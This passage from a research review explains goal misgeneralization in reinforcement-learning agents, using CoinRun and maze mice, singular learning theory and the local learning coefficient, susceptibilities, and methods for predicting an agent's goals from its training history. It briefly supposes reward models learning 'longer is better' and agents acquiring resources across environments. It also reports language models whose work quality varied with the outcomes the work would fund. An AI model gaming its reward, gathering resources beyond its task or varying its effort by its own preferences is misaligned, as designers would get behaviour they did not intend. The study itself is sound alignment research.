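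The researchers suggest that what looks like an editable goal may be a strengthened tendency. The original agent may already have tended to attack nearby cows, mine coal or collect wood. Retraining could have strengthened the tendency to attack cows until it usually overrode the others. The agent would then kill more cows without storing "kill cows" as an aim or planning how to find them. The researchers call such tendencies goal-conditioned reflexes because each is an immediate response to a situation but serves a particular goal. They compare these reflexes to shards.

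A comparison of the copied weights supports this reading. Different rewards changed different sets of weights, whereas a general planner that stored its goal in one place should have changed in the same place each time. It is therefore unclear how the method could make the agent pursue something it had not already learned to do. So few weights changed partly because the method penalized widespread changes. Because the copied weights came from extra training on the new reward, they may also contain a tendency that the original agent lacked, rather than reveal one it already had.

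In an experiment with a much smaller agent, a researcher alternated the reward between picking up a blue key and picking up a purple one. Once the agent had learned both tasks, it could switch between them within 15 rounds of training, faster than it had first learned either. The researcher suspected that most of the network stayed the same while a separate part held the goal, but had not yet looked for that part. Adjusting the strength of two reflexes could also produce such quick switches.

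### A coin that may be missing from the network

Designers can redirect an agent towards the goal they intended only if its network represents that goal in some form. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, suspect that a CoinRun agent does not represent its intended goal. They trained it with the coin always at the far right, then let it ask an expert agent for help in levels where the coin could be anywhere. When it asked because it was unsure which action to take, it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

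The researchers then trained two helper policies directly on the new levels. At each step, a helper chose whether the original agent or the expert would act. One helper received the game image, and the other received only the activations in the original agent's second-to-last layer. The table shows how often each helper chose the expert.

| What the helper saw | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
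| The game picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper given the picture called on the expert only when there was a coin. The helper given the activations did so more often when there was no coin, mostly near ledges, where the expert's choice of jump often mattered. Trinh and colleagues infer that the activations contain no information about the coin.

The evidence is indirect. The helper might have relied on ledges because they were a good enough cue, even if it could have detected the coin. Or an earlier layer might encode the coin and later layers discard it, as in the Heist agent, where the current target was easy to read from the middle layers but could not be read from the last one. A linear probe for the coin at every layer would be a more direct test. Langosco and colleagues' own CoinRun agent missed the coin slightly less often than a coin-blind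 policy would have, so at least that agent probably detected it to some extent.

If Trinh and colleagues are right, their explanation accounts for the difference between their agent and the mouse. The mouse had to find the cheese within a 5-by-5 region, so it needed to encode the cheese's position, whereas the CoinRun agent could collect every coin by running to the wall. The maze networks also fit this explanation, because those trained with the cheese in the corner square, or within the top right 2-by-2 squares, did not pursue cheese outside the top right region.

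### The same training, a different preference

These searches also assume that the agent's goal corresponds to something people would recognise. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it later chose a yellow gem over a red line, apparently because it gave colour more weight than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler explanation after training more than 1,000 agents.

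The researchers first noticed that the original test was flawed because shrinking the picture to the network's input size made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They redesigned the objects, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

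A digital picture consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent trained to find a yellow line can therefore learn to use either channel equally well. If it relies on the green channel and is then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem on a black background, it goes to the gem because it can't detect the line. If the line is green, it can detect both objects. An apparent preference for a colour or shape may therefore depend on which objects the agent can detect.

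To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green line, and that choice accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). The colour channel thus explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

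A researcher who probed one of these agents for "yellow" or "line" might get a high score for both, even though neither guided the agent. The agent followed brightness in one colour channel, which most people would not list as a possible goal.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may not hold if the network is retrained with a different seed. This applies to the cheese channels and to the Heist and Craftax results, each of which depends mainly on one trained network. Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of 13 maze networks but looked for the channels in only one. Repeating the search in networks trained from other seeds would show whether this kind of training usually produces cheese channels.

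## Why policies and goals change in stages

A simulated mouse trained in one set of mazes may learn to go to the cheese, while one trained in a slightly different set learns to go to a corner. A single mouse can also head for the corner for a thousand training steps or more, while its score hardly changes, and then switch to the cheese fairly quickly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) explains such switches with a theory that weighs a policy's regret against its complexity, and tests the theory on a small agent in a grid.

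### From the corner to the cheese

The task is a maze environment called "cheese in the corner," from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). It resembles the mazes in which Langosco and colleagues' mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese, but the corner is at the top left. In most levels where the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse seeking the cheese behaves differently from one seeking the corner.

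Elliott and colleagues removed the inner walls, leaving an open grid of 11 by 11 squares that the mouse sees in full. With discount factor γ, the mouse's return is γ^{T−1} if it reaches the cheese in T steps and zero if it runs out of time. A mixing parameter α sets the fraction of levels in which the cheese can be anywhere. In the rest, the cheese is in the top left corner. The mouse learns to seek the corner when α = 0, but has no reason to favour it when α = 1.

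The agent is a convolutional network with nearly 200,000 weights and no value function. It learns by REINFORCE, a simple method that makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The mouse and cheese can occupy only 14,520 combinations of squares, so the researchers could calculate the regret of any checkpoint exactly.

For values of α between the extremes, training typically goes through three phases:

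1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees.
2. It takes a shortest path to the top left corner, and picks one that passes through the cheese if there is one.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever that is.

In phase 1, the mouse usually reaches the corner but wastes moves by walking into walls. In phase 2, it wastes no moves, but it finds the cheese only if the cheese is on the way to the corner. A few runs had another phase, in which the mouse took a shortest path to the cheese only when it started on one side of the cheese. This behavior fits neither "seek the corner" nor "seek the cheese".

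The researchers compared each checkpoint's action probabilities in every position with those that define a phase, and assigned the checkpoint to that phase if the distance was below 15% of the maximum. This method requires someone to describe each phase beforehand, which is feasible in an empty grid but much harder in a game such as Dota 2.

### The volume around a solution

The theory measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. Take a solution w* and allow the regret to rise by up to ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings that stay within this allowance. For small ε,

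V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^{m−1}

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The constant c and the whole number m matter much less. The table shows three imaginary networks with two weights each. If w₂ has no effect, it can vary only between −1 and 1.

| Rise in regret near the solution | V(ε) | λ | Growth in V when ε grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 10,000-fold |
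| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 4ε^{1/2} | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | 4ε^{1/4} | 1/4 | 10-fold |

In the first network, both weights have to be right, so requiring a lower regret rules out nearly all nearby settings. In the third, one weight is irrelevant and the other can be somewhat off without raising the regret much. The lower the LLC, the more nearby settings work about equally well. If the regret rose with the square of every weight, the LLC would be half the number of weights. Neural networks can have far lower LLCs because changing their weights in many directions barely affects the regret.

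*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a study of networks that generalise long after fitting their training data, points out that the LLC stays the same under a smooth change of the coordinates used to describe the weights. Curvature, a more familiar measure of how sharply the loss rises around a solution, can change.

The LLC describes a particular setting of the weights, though. Two networks can follow the same policy and have different LLCs, for instance because one computes its actions in a more roundabout way.

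Nobody can measure a volume in 200,000 dimensions directly, so Elliott and colleagues estimated λ by sampling. From a checkpoint w*, they let the weights take 6,000 small steps. Each step combined random noise with a push towards lower regret and a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average regret along the walk − regret at w*)

The estimate uses nβ = 1,000, where nβ controls how strongly the walk penalizes regret. If the weights can't move far from w* without raising regret, the noise keeps moving the network to worse policies, and the estimate is high.

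### Regret against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, connects this volume to learning. Imagine a learner that keeps every possible setting of the weights in play and, after n trajectories, gives each setting w a probability

p(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n·G_n(w))

G_n(w) is the regret of w estimated from the n trajectories, and φ(w) is the probability of w before any data. Settings with high regret lose probability exponentially as n grows. This resembles Bayesian inference, with regret in place of the usual measure of how well a model fits its data.

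To find out which solution this learner prefers, add up the probability in a small region around each one. Settings whose regret exceeds that of w* by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, and the volume of the rest is roughly (1/n)^λ. The region's total is therefore about exp(−n·G_n(w*)) · n^{−λ}. The negative logarithm of this total is called the free energy:

F_n = n·G_n(w*) + λ·log n

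The learner puts most of its probability in the region with the lowest F_n. The first term penalises regret and grows in proportion to n. The second penalises complexity and grows only in proportion to the natural logarithm of n, so complexity matters most when there is little data. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including one for the prior φ. Watanabe established the formula for supervised learning, and Elliott and colleagues later proved a version for regret.

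Now compare a simple solution 1 with a more complex solution 2 that has lower regret. Write δG = G₁ − G₂ for the regret that solution 2 saves and δλ = λ₂ − λ₁ for its extra complexity. Then

F_n(1) − F_n(2) = n·δG − δλ·log n

The learner is indifferent when this difference is zero, which happens at a critical sample size n* such that

n*/log n* = δλ/δG

Below n* it prefers the simple solution, and above n* the one with lower regret.

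### An illustration with three phases

The experiment gave mean LLC estimates of 28.4, 126.2 and 328.7 for phases 1, 2 and 3. The calculation uses invented regrets of 0.10, 0.05 and 0 for these phases, so it illustrates the formula but does not predict when a real agent will switch.

For the first switch, δλ/δG = 97.8/0.05 ≈ 1,955, which gives n* ≈ 19,300. For the second, 202.5/0.05 = 4,050 gives n* ≈ 43,200. The free energies at three sample sizes show the preference changing:

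| n | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,262 | 1,662 | 3,027 | Phase 1 |
| 30,000 | 3,293 | 2,801 | 3,389 | Phase 2 |
| 60,000 | 6,313 | 4,389 | 3,616 | Phase 3 |

The switches are abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. Just 100 trajectories past the first critical size, the odds favour phase 2 by about 90 to 1.

The learner passes through a middle phase only if the first critical size is smaller than the second. If phase 2 reduced regret by only 0.02 and phase 3 reduced it by another 0.08, the first ratio would be about 4,890 and the second about 2,530, so the learner would go straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

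The sample sizes in the example don't correspond to amounts of training. The real agent collected 9,600 rollouts of 64 moves for every update of its weights, so 19,300 trajectories would be about two updates. According to a formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs, the switch to phase 2 took about 990 updates with these settings, or 9.5 million rollouts.

### Opposing staircases

The researchers trained 14 or 15 agents from different random seeds for each of 12 combinations of α (0.4 to 0.7) and γ (0.97 to 0.99). For the LLC, they used 25 agents trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, because this combination most often produced both transitions. They detected all three phases in 23 of these runs.

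| Phase | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1: up or left | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2: to the corner | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3: to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret falls in steps during training, and the LLC rises in steps at the same moments. The researchers call this pattern "opposing staircases". However, LLC estimates vary widely within a phase. An estimate of 200 is within 1.6 standard deviations of the mean for both phase 2 and phase 3, so a sudden rise within one run is more informative than a single estimate, which can't reliably distinguish the two phases.

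Agents trained with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7 were never seen to enter phase 2, and some trained with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7 skipped it too. The free-energy formula can explain this. Phase 2 improves on phase 1 mainly by wasting fewer moves, and wasted moves reduce the return less when γ is close to 1. For a mouse on the top row, ten squares from cheese in the corner, going straight there instead of moving up or left at random raises the expected return by 0.15 if γ = 0.98, but by only 0.09 if γ = 0.99. A larger α also makes phase 3 more rewarding relative to phase 2. Raising either γ or α therefore narrows the range of sample sizes in which phase 2 is the best compromise.

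In the second half of phase 3, the LLC estimate gradually fell, although the mouse kept taking the same kind of route. The researchers think training was simplifying how the network carried out a policy it had already learned. The overall size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, so it does not explain this pattern. The fall is also some evidence that the LLC is not just another measure of regret. The two are not linearly related across the three phases (p ≈ 0.0001), and here the LLC estimate falls while regret stays about the same.

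In a further test, the researchers estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner. Agents in phases 2 and 3 both play these levels perfectly, so their behaviour and regret on them don't show which phase they are in. The LLC estimate still often jumped or changed trend at the transition. This would be useful when a tester has only levels like CoinRun's training levels, where the intended and unintended goals lead to the same behaviour. But the estimates were much noisier than before, both within and between runs, and these agents had also trained on other levels.

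Stages also appear in other tasks. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* had already tracked the LLC through the training of a transformer. The burst of concepts that became readable in AlphaZero after about 32,000 steps might also be a transition between stages, but the researchers who found it did not measure the LLC.

### A simpler policy in the way

According to Elliott and colleagues, people usually assume that later policies refine and add to earlier ones. If an agent has not reached the best policy, they blame a flaw in the optimisation or a lack of computing power. The theory suggests another possibility, that a simpler policy is the better choice for the amount of data so far and holds back the optimal one. This happens when

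δλ > (n/log n) · δG

The researchers call a policy misaligned if its regret exceeds what the designer will allow. Stopping their main example run at step 2,000 would have produced an agent that is very good at reaching the corner, though the designer might have wanted one that seeks cheese.

A flat regret curve is therefore weak evidence that training has finished. In a later experiment by the same team, only 35% of 105 agents trained with α = 0.6 had reached phase 3, when the mouse seeks the cheese, by step 5,000. By the end of the run at step 16,270, 91% had.

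Longer training helps only if the training levels separate the two goals. With α = 0, seeking the corner and seeking the cheese earn the same return, so δG = 0 and the formula favours the simpler policy however large n is. CoinRun's original levels also failed to separate the intended goal from a simpler one, and moving the coin in a few of them made the regret gap positive. In the grid, the regret gap between phases 2 and 3 is proportional to α. If the LLCs stay the same, halving α slightly more than doubles the critical sample size.

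The definition of misalignment is broad enough to include both the phase 1 mouse, which is mostly incompetent, and the phase 2 mouse, which skilfully goes to the wrong place. Regret alone can't distinguish these two kinds of failure.

Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to cases they did not test. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, might learn "longer is better" because that rule is simpler than recognising quality. An agent trained in many environments might acquire resources in all of them because that is simpler to represent than a tailored policy for each. Both examples depend on the unwanted behaviour having the lower LLC, which would need to be measured.

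### Does the theory explain the training run?

The theorem concerns an idealised learner that considers all weight settings at once. A real agent has one setting and changes it by small steps along an estimated gradient. The ideal learner can move its probability between regions however far apart they are, but gradient descent has to find a path between them. Elliott and colleagues say that relating the two is still an open problem. The formula also leaves out the order in which the agent meets its training levels, which may affect gradient descent.

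Poor exploration could explain the long stay in phase 2 even if complexity plays no part. In this phase the mouse goes to the corner almost every time, so when the cheese is elsewhere, it seldom reaches the cheese by accident and seldom receives the reward that would teach it a better route. The LLC would still rise afterwards if policies that respond to more of the picture need more precisely set weights. The staircases therefore support the claim that later policies are more complex, but not yet the claim that complexity delayed them. A sharper test would compare tasks with the same regret gap and the same chance of finding the cheese by accident but different LLC gaps.

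The theorem also assumes, roughly, that no episode can turn out better than the best policy would do on average from the same start. This holds in the grid because every move has a fixed result. It would fail on a slippery floor, where a lucky slide might carry the mouse to the cheese sooner than the best policy would on average. It would also fail in many games with dice or random opponents. The proof also requires the policy to be a real analytic function of the weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. The experiment's network uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

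The LLC estimates are also uncertain. Barez and colleagues describe the LLC as a measure for weights that have converged to a local minimum, but an agent that later leaves phase 2 by following the gradient may never have been at one. If it wasn't, the random walk can reach better policies than the checkpoint's, and the researchers chose their settings partly to avoid this.

The estimate also describes a fairly wide neighbourhood of the checkpoint, rather than the limit of small ε in the definition. With nβ = 1,000, an estimate of 328.7 means that the networks visited on the walk had on average 0.33 more regret than the checkpoint. The best possible return is less than 1, so these are much worse agents. The sampling method also has a known bias, which is another reason to trust comparisons between estimates more than the values themselves.

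Even a perfect measurement of the LLC would not identify the agent's goal. If the researchers had put the cheese in the bottom right corner during training, the mouse would presumably have learned to go there, with about the same LLC. The LLC can show that the agent has changed and roughly how complex the new solution is. The researchers found out that the mouse had switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese by looking at where it went. They could check every position in this grid, which is impossible in almost any environment of practical interest.

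### Locating the change

A single LLC for the whole network also doesn't show where a change took place. Elliott and colleagues proposed measuring each layer separately by varying its weights while holding the others fixed. They did this on the same grid a few months later in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026).

In phase 1, the last two layers accounted for most of the complexity. This makes sense because the mouse ignored the picture, so the layers that process it could change without much effect. When phase 2 began, the LLCs of the convolutional layers rose sharply and became the largest. The mouse now had to use the cheese's location, at least to avoid overshooting it. The LLCs of all the layers peaked at the start of phase 3.

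A susceptibility links a layer to particular situations. Suppose that training used slightly more levels starting from a position s (a placement of mouse and cheese):

new distribution = (1 − h) · old distribution + h · (always start at s)

The susceptibility of a layer to s is approximately the rate at which the layer's LLC changes as h increases from zero. A positive susceptibility means that more levels like s would make the layer's part of the solution more complex, and a negative one means they would make it simpler. The researchers estimate this rate without retraining the agent, using the same kind of random walk to measure how the regret from s varies with the regret caused by changes in that layer. Each starting position gets six susceptibilities, one for each part of the network.

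In phase 1, most starting positions from which the mouse could not reach the cheese had susceptibilities near zero, except for two small groups. In one, the cheese was just below the top left corner and the mouse was in the top row. In the other, the cheese was just to the right of that corner and the mouse was in the left column. Elliott and colleagues suspected these starting positions helped the agent reach phase 3, so they removed the positions from training. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions near the bottom right corner from another set of runs.

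| Starts removed | Runs | In phase 3 by step 5,000 | In phase 3 by step 16,270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image starts | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| The two groups | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

The two groups contain only about 20 of the 14,520 possible starts, and less than 0.1% of the training levels would have used them. Measuring a susceptibility in phase 1 thus identified a tiny part of the training data that affected whether the agent later learned to seek the cheese. The result also fits the exploration explanation, because a mouse that heads for the corner from these starts ends up next to the cheese, where one stray move earns the reward.

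At the start of phase 3, the susceptibilities split into two clusters. One contained mostly starts from which the phase 2 mouse had already reached the cheese, and the other mostly starts from which it had not. The researchers suggest that the network kept a simple routine for the old cases and added a more complex one for the new cases. Over the rest of the phase, the clusters moved closer together and the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold, while the LLC fell. On this reading, training gradually merged the two routines although the mouse's behaviour stayed the same.

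To test whether the clusters reflect real differences in the network, the researchers tried to steer the mouse away from the cheese. They took the activations for a position, added part of the difference between these and the activations with the cheese on the opposite side, and measured how much they had to add to change the mouse's preferred move. In agents trained with α = 1, the directions that the susceptibilities set apart were harder to steer at the last layer before the output in 76% of 79 runs. These agents never had a reason to favour any direction. The direction that stood out varied between runs and depended mainly on the starting weights.

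Other results fit less well with the idea that an old routine merges with a new one. Among agents trained with α = 0.5, the mouse was harder to steer when it was to the right of the cheese or below it, even in runs where the susceptibilities had not distinguished those directions. Agents that had skipped phase 2 showed more of this difference, both at the start of phase 3 and at the end of training, although they should have shown less if it were left over from phase 2. The difference also did not fade as the LLC fell. Steering and susceptibilities therefore seem to detect partly different things, and the merging account remains a hypothesis.

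*Patterning* (2026) proposes using the link between data and structure in the other direction, by choosing training data based on susceptibilities so that training favours one internal solution over another. A simple version worked in the grid. When the researchers replaced 30% of the uniform levels with ones where the mouse starts directly to the right of the cheese, that direction alone stood out in 77 of 100 runs, compared with about 15% of runs without the change. This altered how the network implemented its policy, but the researchers did not use it to influence whether the mouse went to the corner or the cheese.

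Estimating the LLC takes a lot of compute. Training one mouse took about three hours on a single graphics card, and estimating the LLC of just one checkpoint took about five. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) nevertheless reports that researchers have applied the LLC and related susceptibility methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. At that size nobody can compare the policy with a list of known phases, so researchers would mainly use a jump in one layer's LLC to decide which layer to probe and which checkpoints to compare.

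## Predicting an agent's goals from its training history

Searching a network for its goals can mislead researchers, because a probe may find something that the agent never uses and an edit may work through an unusual pathway. It would help to have good predictions of the agent's goals beforehand, to compare with what they find inside the network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history, without reading any activations. They treated goals as hidden variables, a handful of numbers that change during training and determine which objects the agent prefers.

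### Coloured shapes in a maze

Each agent is a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights that takes a picture of a whole 8-by-8 maze as input. A training maze contains one goal object, which is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other move.

Brown and Young first trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, one for each combination of colour and shape. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the predictions, they also trained agents in mazes with a distractor (an object that gives no reward), which brought the total to 298.

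An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could have learned to seek red things or to seek crosses. Both goals lead to the red cross, so, as in CoinRun, the reward can't show which one the agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Giving the agent a choice between a red ring and a black cross distinguishes the two goals.

Each test maze offered a choice between two objects from a set of 24, in four colours and six shapes. The set included green objects, circles and hollow diamonds, which had never been goals. Brown and Young ran each agent through 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 moves.

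### Twenty-four scores for 276 choices

To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young gave each object a score s and used the Boltzmann choice formula:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(s_A − s_B)})

If a black cross has a score of 2 and a red ring has 0.5, the agent should choose the cross 82% of the time. "Neither" can be a third option with a score of 0. The probabilities are then in the ratio e² : e^0.5 : 1, which gives 74% for the cross, 16% for the ring and 10% for neither.

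The formula requires the choices to be consistent. If an agent prefers A to B by 4 to 1, and B to C by 4 to 1, it has to prefer A to C by 16 to 1. No set of scores can describe an agent that has the first two preferences but prefers C to A.

Training does not force an agent to be consistent about objects it has never seen together. To test for this consistency, Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often for 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

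### What the first goal leaves behind

Brown and Young measured how strongly an agent favoured a feature, such as the colour red, by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. Some features are more salient than others, meaning they have more influence on what an agent pursues after training. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

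Black was the least salient feature, but it is also the colour of the maze walls, so black objects may be harder to pick out by colour. As in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments with coloured lines and gems, a score may reflect what an agent can detect as well as what it pursues.

Early goals often persisted through the second stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, and had also learned to favour crosses. Agents trained on more features tended to pursue more objects.

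When the two goals had a feature in common, the first affected what the agent learned from the second. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent favoured red more strongly than before but had learned much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Presumably it could already reach the new goal by going to whatever was red, so learning the shape would have added little reward. The learning curves fit this explanation, since reward often dropped when the goal changed, but in some runs it did not because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

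Reversing the order in which an agent was trained on two goals could change its final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but made no strong difference if they had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network with ten hidden variables, as many as there are colours and shapes. It then trains these variables on the same sequence of goals:

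1. Set all ten variables, w, to the same starting value w₀.
2. Calculate the value of the current goal, v = φ · S·w. Here φ is a list with a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature, and S is a table of numbers that sets how salient each feature is.
3. Convert v into the probability of reaching the goal, p = 1/(1 + e^{−v}).
4. Change w slightly in the direction that increases J = p + τ·h(p). The entropy h(p) is largest when p is 0.5, so τ stops p from rising all the way to 1.
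5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 100 updates, then start the next stage with the current w.
6. After the last stage, calculate the values of all 24 objects and use them as scores in the choice formula.

The direction of each update is

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

The first factor shrinks to zero as v approaches 1/τ, so learning stops once the goal is valuable enough. The last factor confines the change to the goal's features and any others that S links to them. Any distractor competes with the goal in the formula for p, and training also tends to lower the distractor's value.

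A simplified case shows why early goals matter. Suppose all features are equally salient and independent, all variables start at 0, and τ = 0.5, so learning stops when the goal's value reaches 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
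| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because red is worth 1. The second stage needs to add only 1 more, split equally between red and cross, and it leaves diamond's value unchanged. The agent would then choose a black diamond over a black cross 62% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded it only for reaching crosses. In the last row, the goals share no feature, so reversing their order would give the same result.

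Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound later added to the light. Brown and Young took part of their inspiration from the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts this effect.

In the real method, S has 55 adjustable entries. Brown and Young fitted these, along with τ and w₀, to the agents' choices, using the same 57 values for all agents. The fitted strengths, which act as learning rates, are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Training on a red cross should therefore put about two thirds of the goal's value into its shape, while training on a red diamond should put slightly more value into its colour than its shape. Other entries link features to each other, so training on a cross, for example, lowers the value of rings.

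### How accurate the predictions are

Brown and Young measured the error of a prediction by its KL divergence from what the agent did:

D = Σ p̂ · ln(p̂/q)

The sum covers the three outcomes, p̂ is each outcome's observed frequency, and q is its predicted probability. A perfect prediction scores 0. If the observed frequencies were 74%, 16% and 10%, as in the earlier example, predicting a third for each outcome would score 0.35.

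The table gives the average error. For the second column, the researchers repeatedly fitted the 57 numbers to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the rest. For the last two, they fitted the numbers only to simple histories and predicted more complicated ones.

| Method | All agents | Held-out histories | One stage to two | No distractor to distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
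| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The error is barely higher for held-out histories, so the method is not just memorising its data. But many held-out histories closely resemble histories in the fitted set, perhaps differing only in the colour of one goal. Predicting two-stage agents from one-stage agents is a harder test, and the method's error was still half that of guessing equal probabilities.

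The full history clearly matters more than the last goal alone. The evidence that order matters is weaker, since a version of the method that ignored order did almost as well in most tests. Brown and Young acknowledge that their method may not fully capture the order effects they observed.

When fitted to all the agents, the method correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when the researchers removed the "neither" outcomes and rescaled the rest. This change probably brought in more pairs where the agent seldom reached either object, so a few episodes decided which one it "preferred".

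Some of the remaining error comes from the scores themselves. Even with 24 scores fitted directly to each agent's choices, the average error was 0.092. Chance variation over 100 episodes would account for only about 0.01, so the agents' choices have some structure that no set of scores captures.

Chance differences between training runs may explain more of the error. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with the same training but different random seeds could have different preferences. Brown and Young used one seed for each agent, so they could not measure this variation, which no method based on the sequence of goals could predict. They also used a single network design and learning algorithm. Because they compared the simulation with agents only at the end of training, it is unknown whether the hidden variables would track an agent through abrupt phase changes within a stage.

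### Developmental Cognitive Interpretability

The maze study is a first test of a wider research agenda called Developmental Cognitive Interpretability. It aims to explain how goals, beliefs and motivations develop over training, and to use the explanation to predict behaviour in situations that would be too dangerous to test. It depends on four assumptions:

1. An AI system's behaviour outside its training situations has some structure.
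2. A small set of interpretable hidden variables can capture that structure.
3. Information about the training, including the network design and the learning algorithm, is enough to predict how the variables change.
4. Researchers can learn these relationships from similar systems and apply them to new training histories and new situations.

The maze results support all four assumptions, though only for one kind of agent in one kind of maze. The agenda's proponents acknowledge that nobody has directly demonstrated assumptions 3 and 4 in language models. They point to scaling laws, which use the size of a language model's training run to estimate how well it will predict text. But a model's general skill could be predictable even if its preferences were not.

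Further evidence is mixed on whether a few variables can describe a language model's preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. A single ranking for each model and type of outcome predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter test to another seven models and found inconsistencies that a single ranking with random noise could not explain. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often fitted such choices better. The extra rankings need not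 be competing values, however, because it took nearly five to describe one model's answers about which US city has more people.

These results are compatible because one ranking can predict most choices and still fail a strict test of consistency. But if a language model switches between rankings, a method like latent policy gradients would have to predict several sets of scores and how often the model uses each.

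### Whether the scores match anything inside

An agent can choose as if a black cross were worth 2 without any part of its network storing that value. A collection of reflexes, like those suggested for the Craftax agent, might produce equally consistent choices. The agenda's proponents reply that a goal or motivation is a description at a level between behaviour and activations. They consider this description justified if it predicts behaviour, even if it doesn't correspond to a particular feature of the network.

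This is a reasonable defence of the maze scores, which do predict choices in unfamiliar pairs, but it does not justify using a score to predict other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman told their language models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition. Rankings of the outcomes predicted the models' choices but not their effort. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, because directly urging them to make an effort improved quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. They also did not simply ignore what their work would fund, because harmful outcomes made its quality worse.

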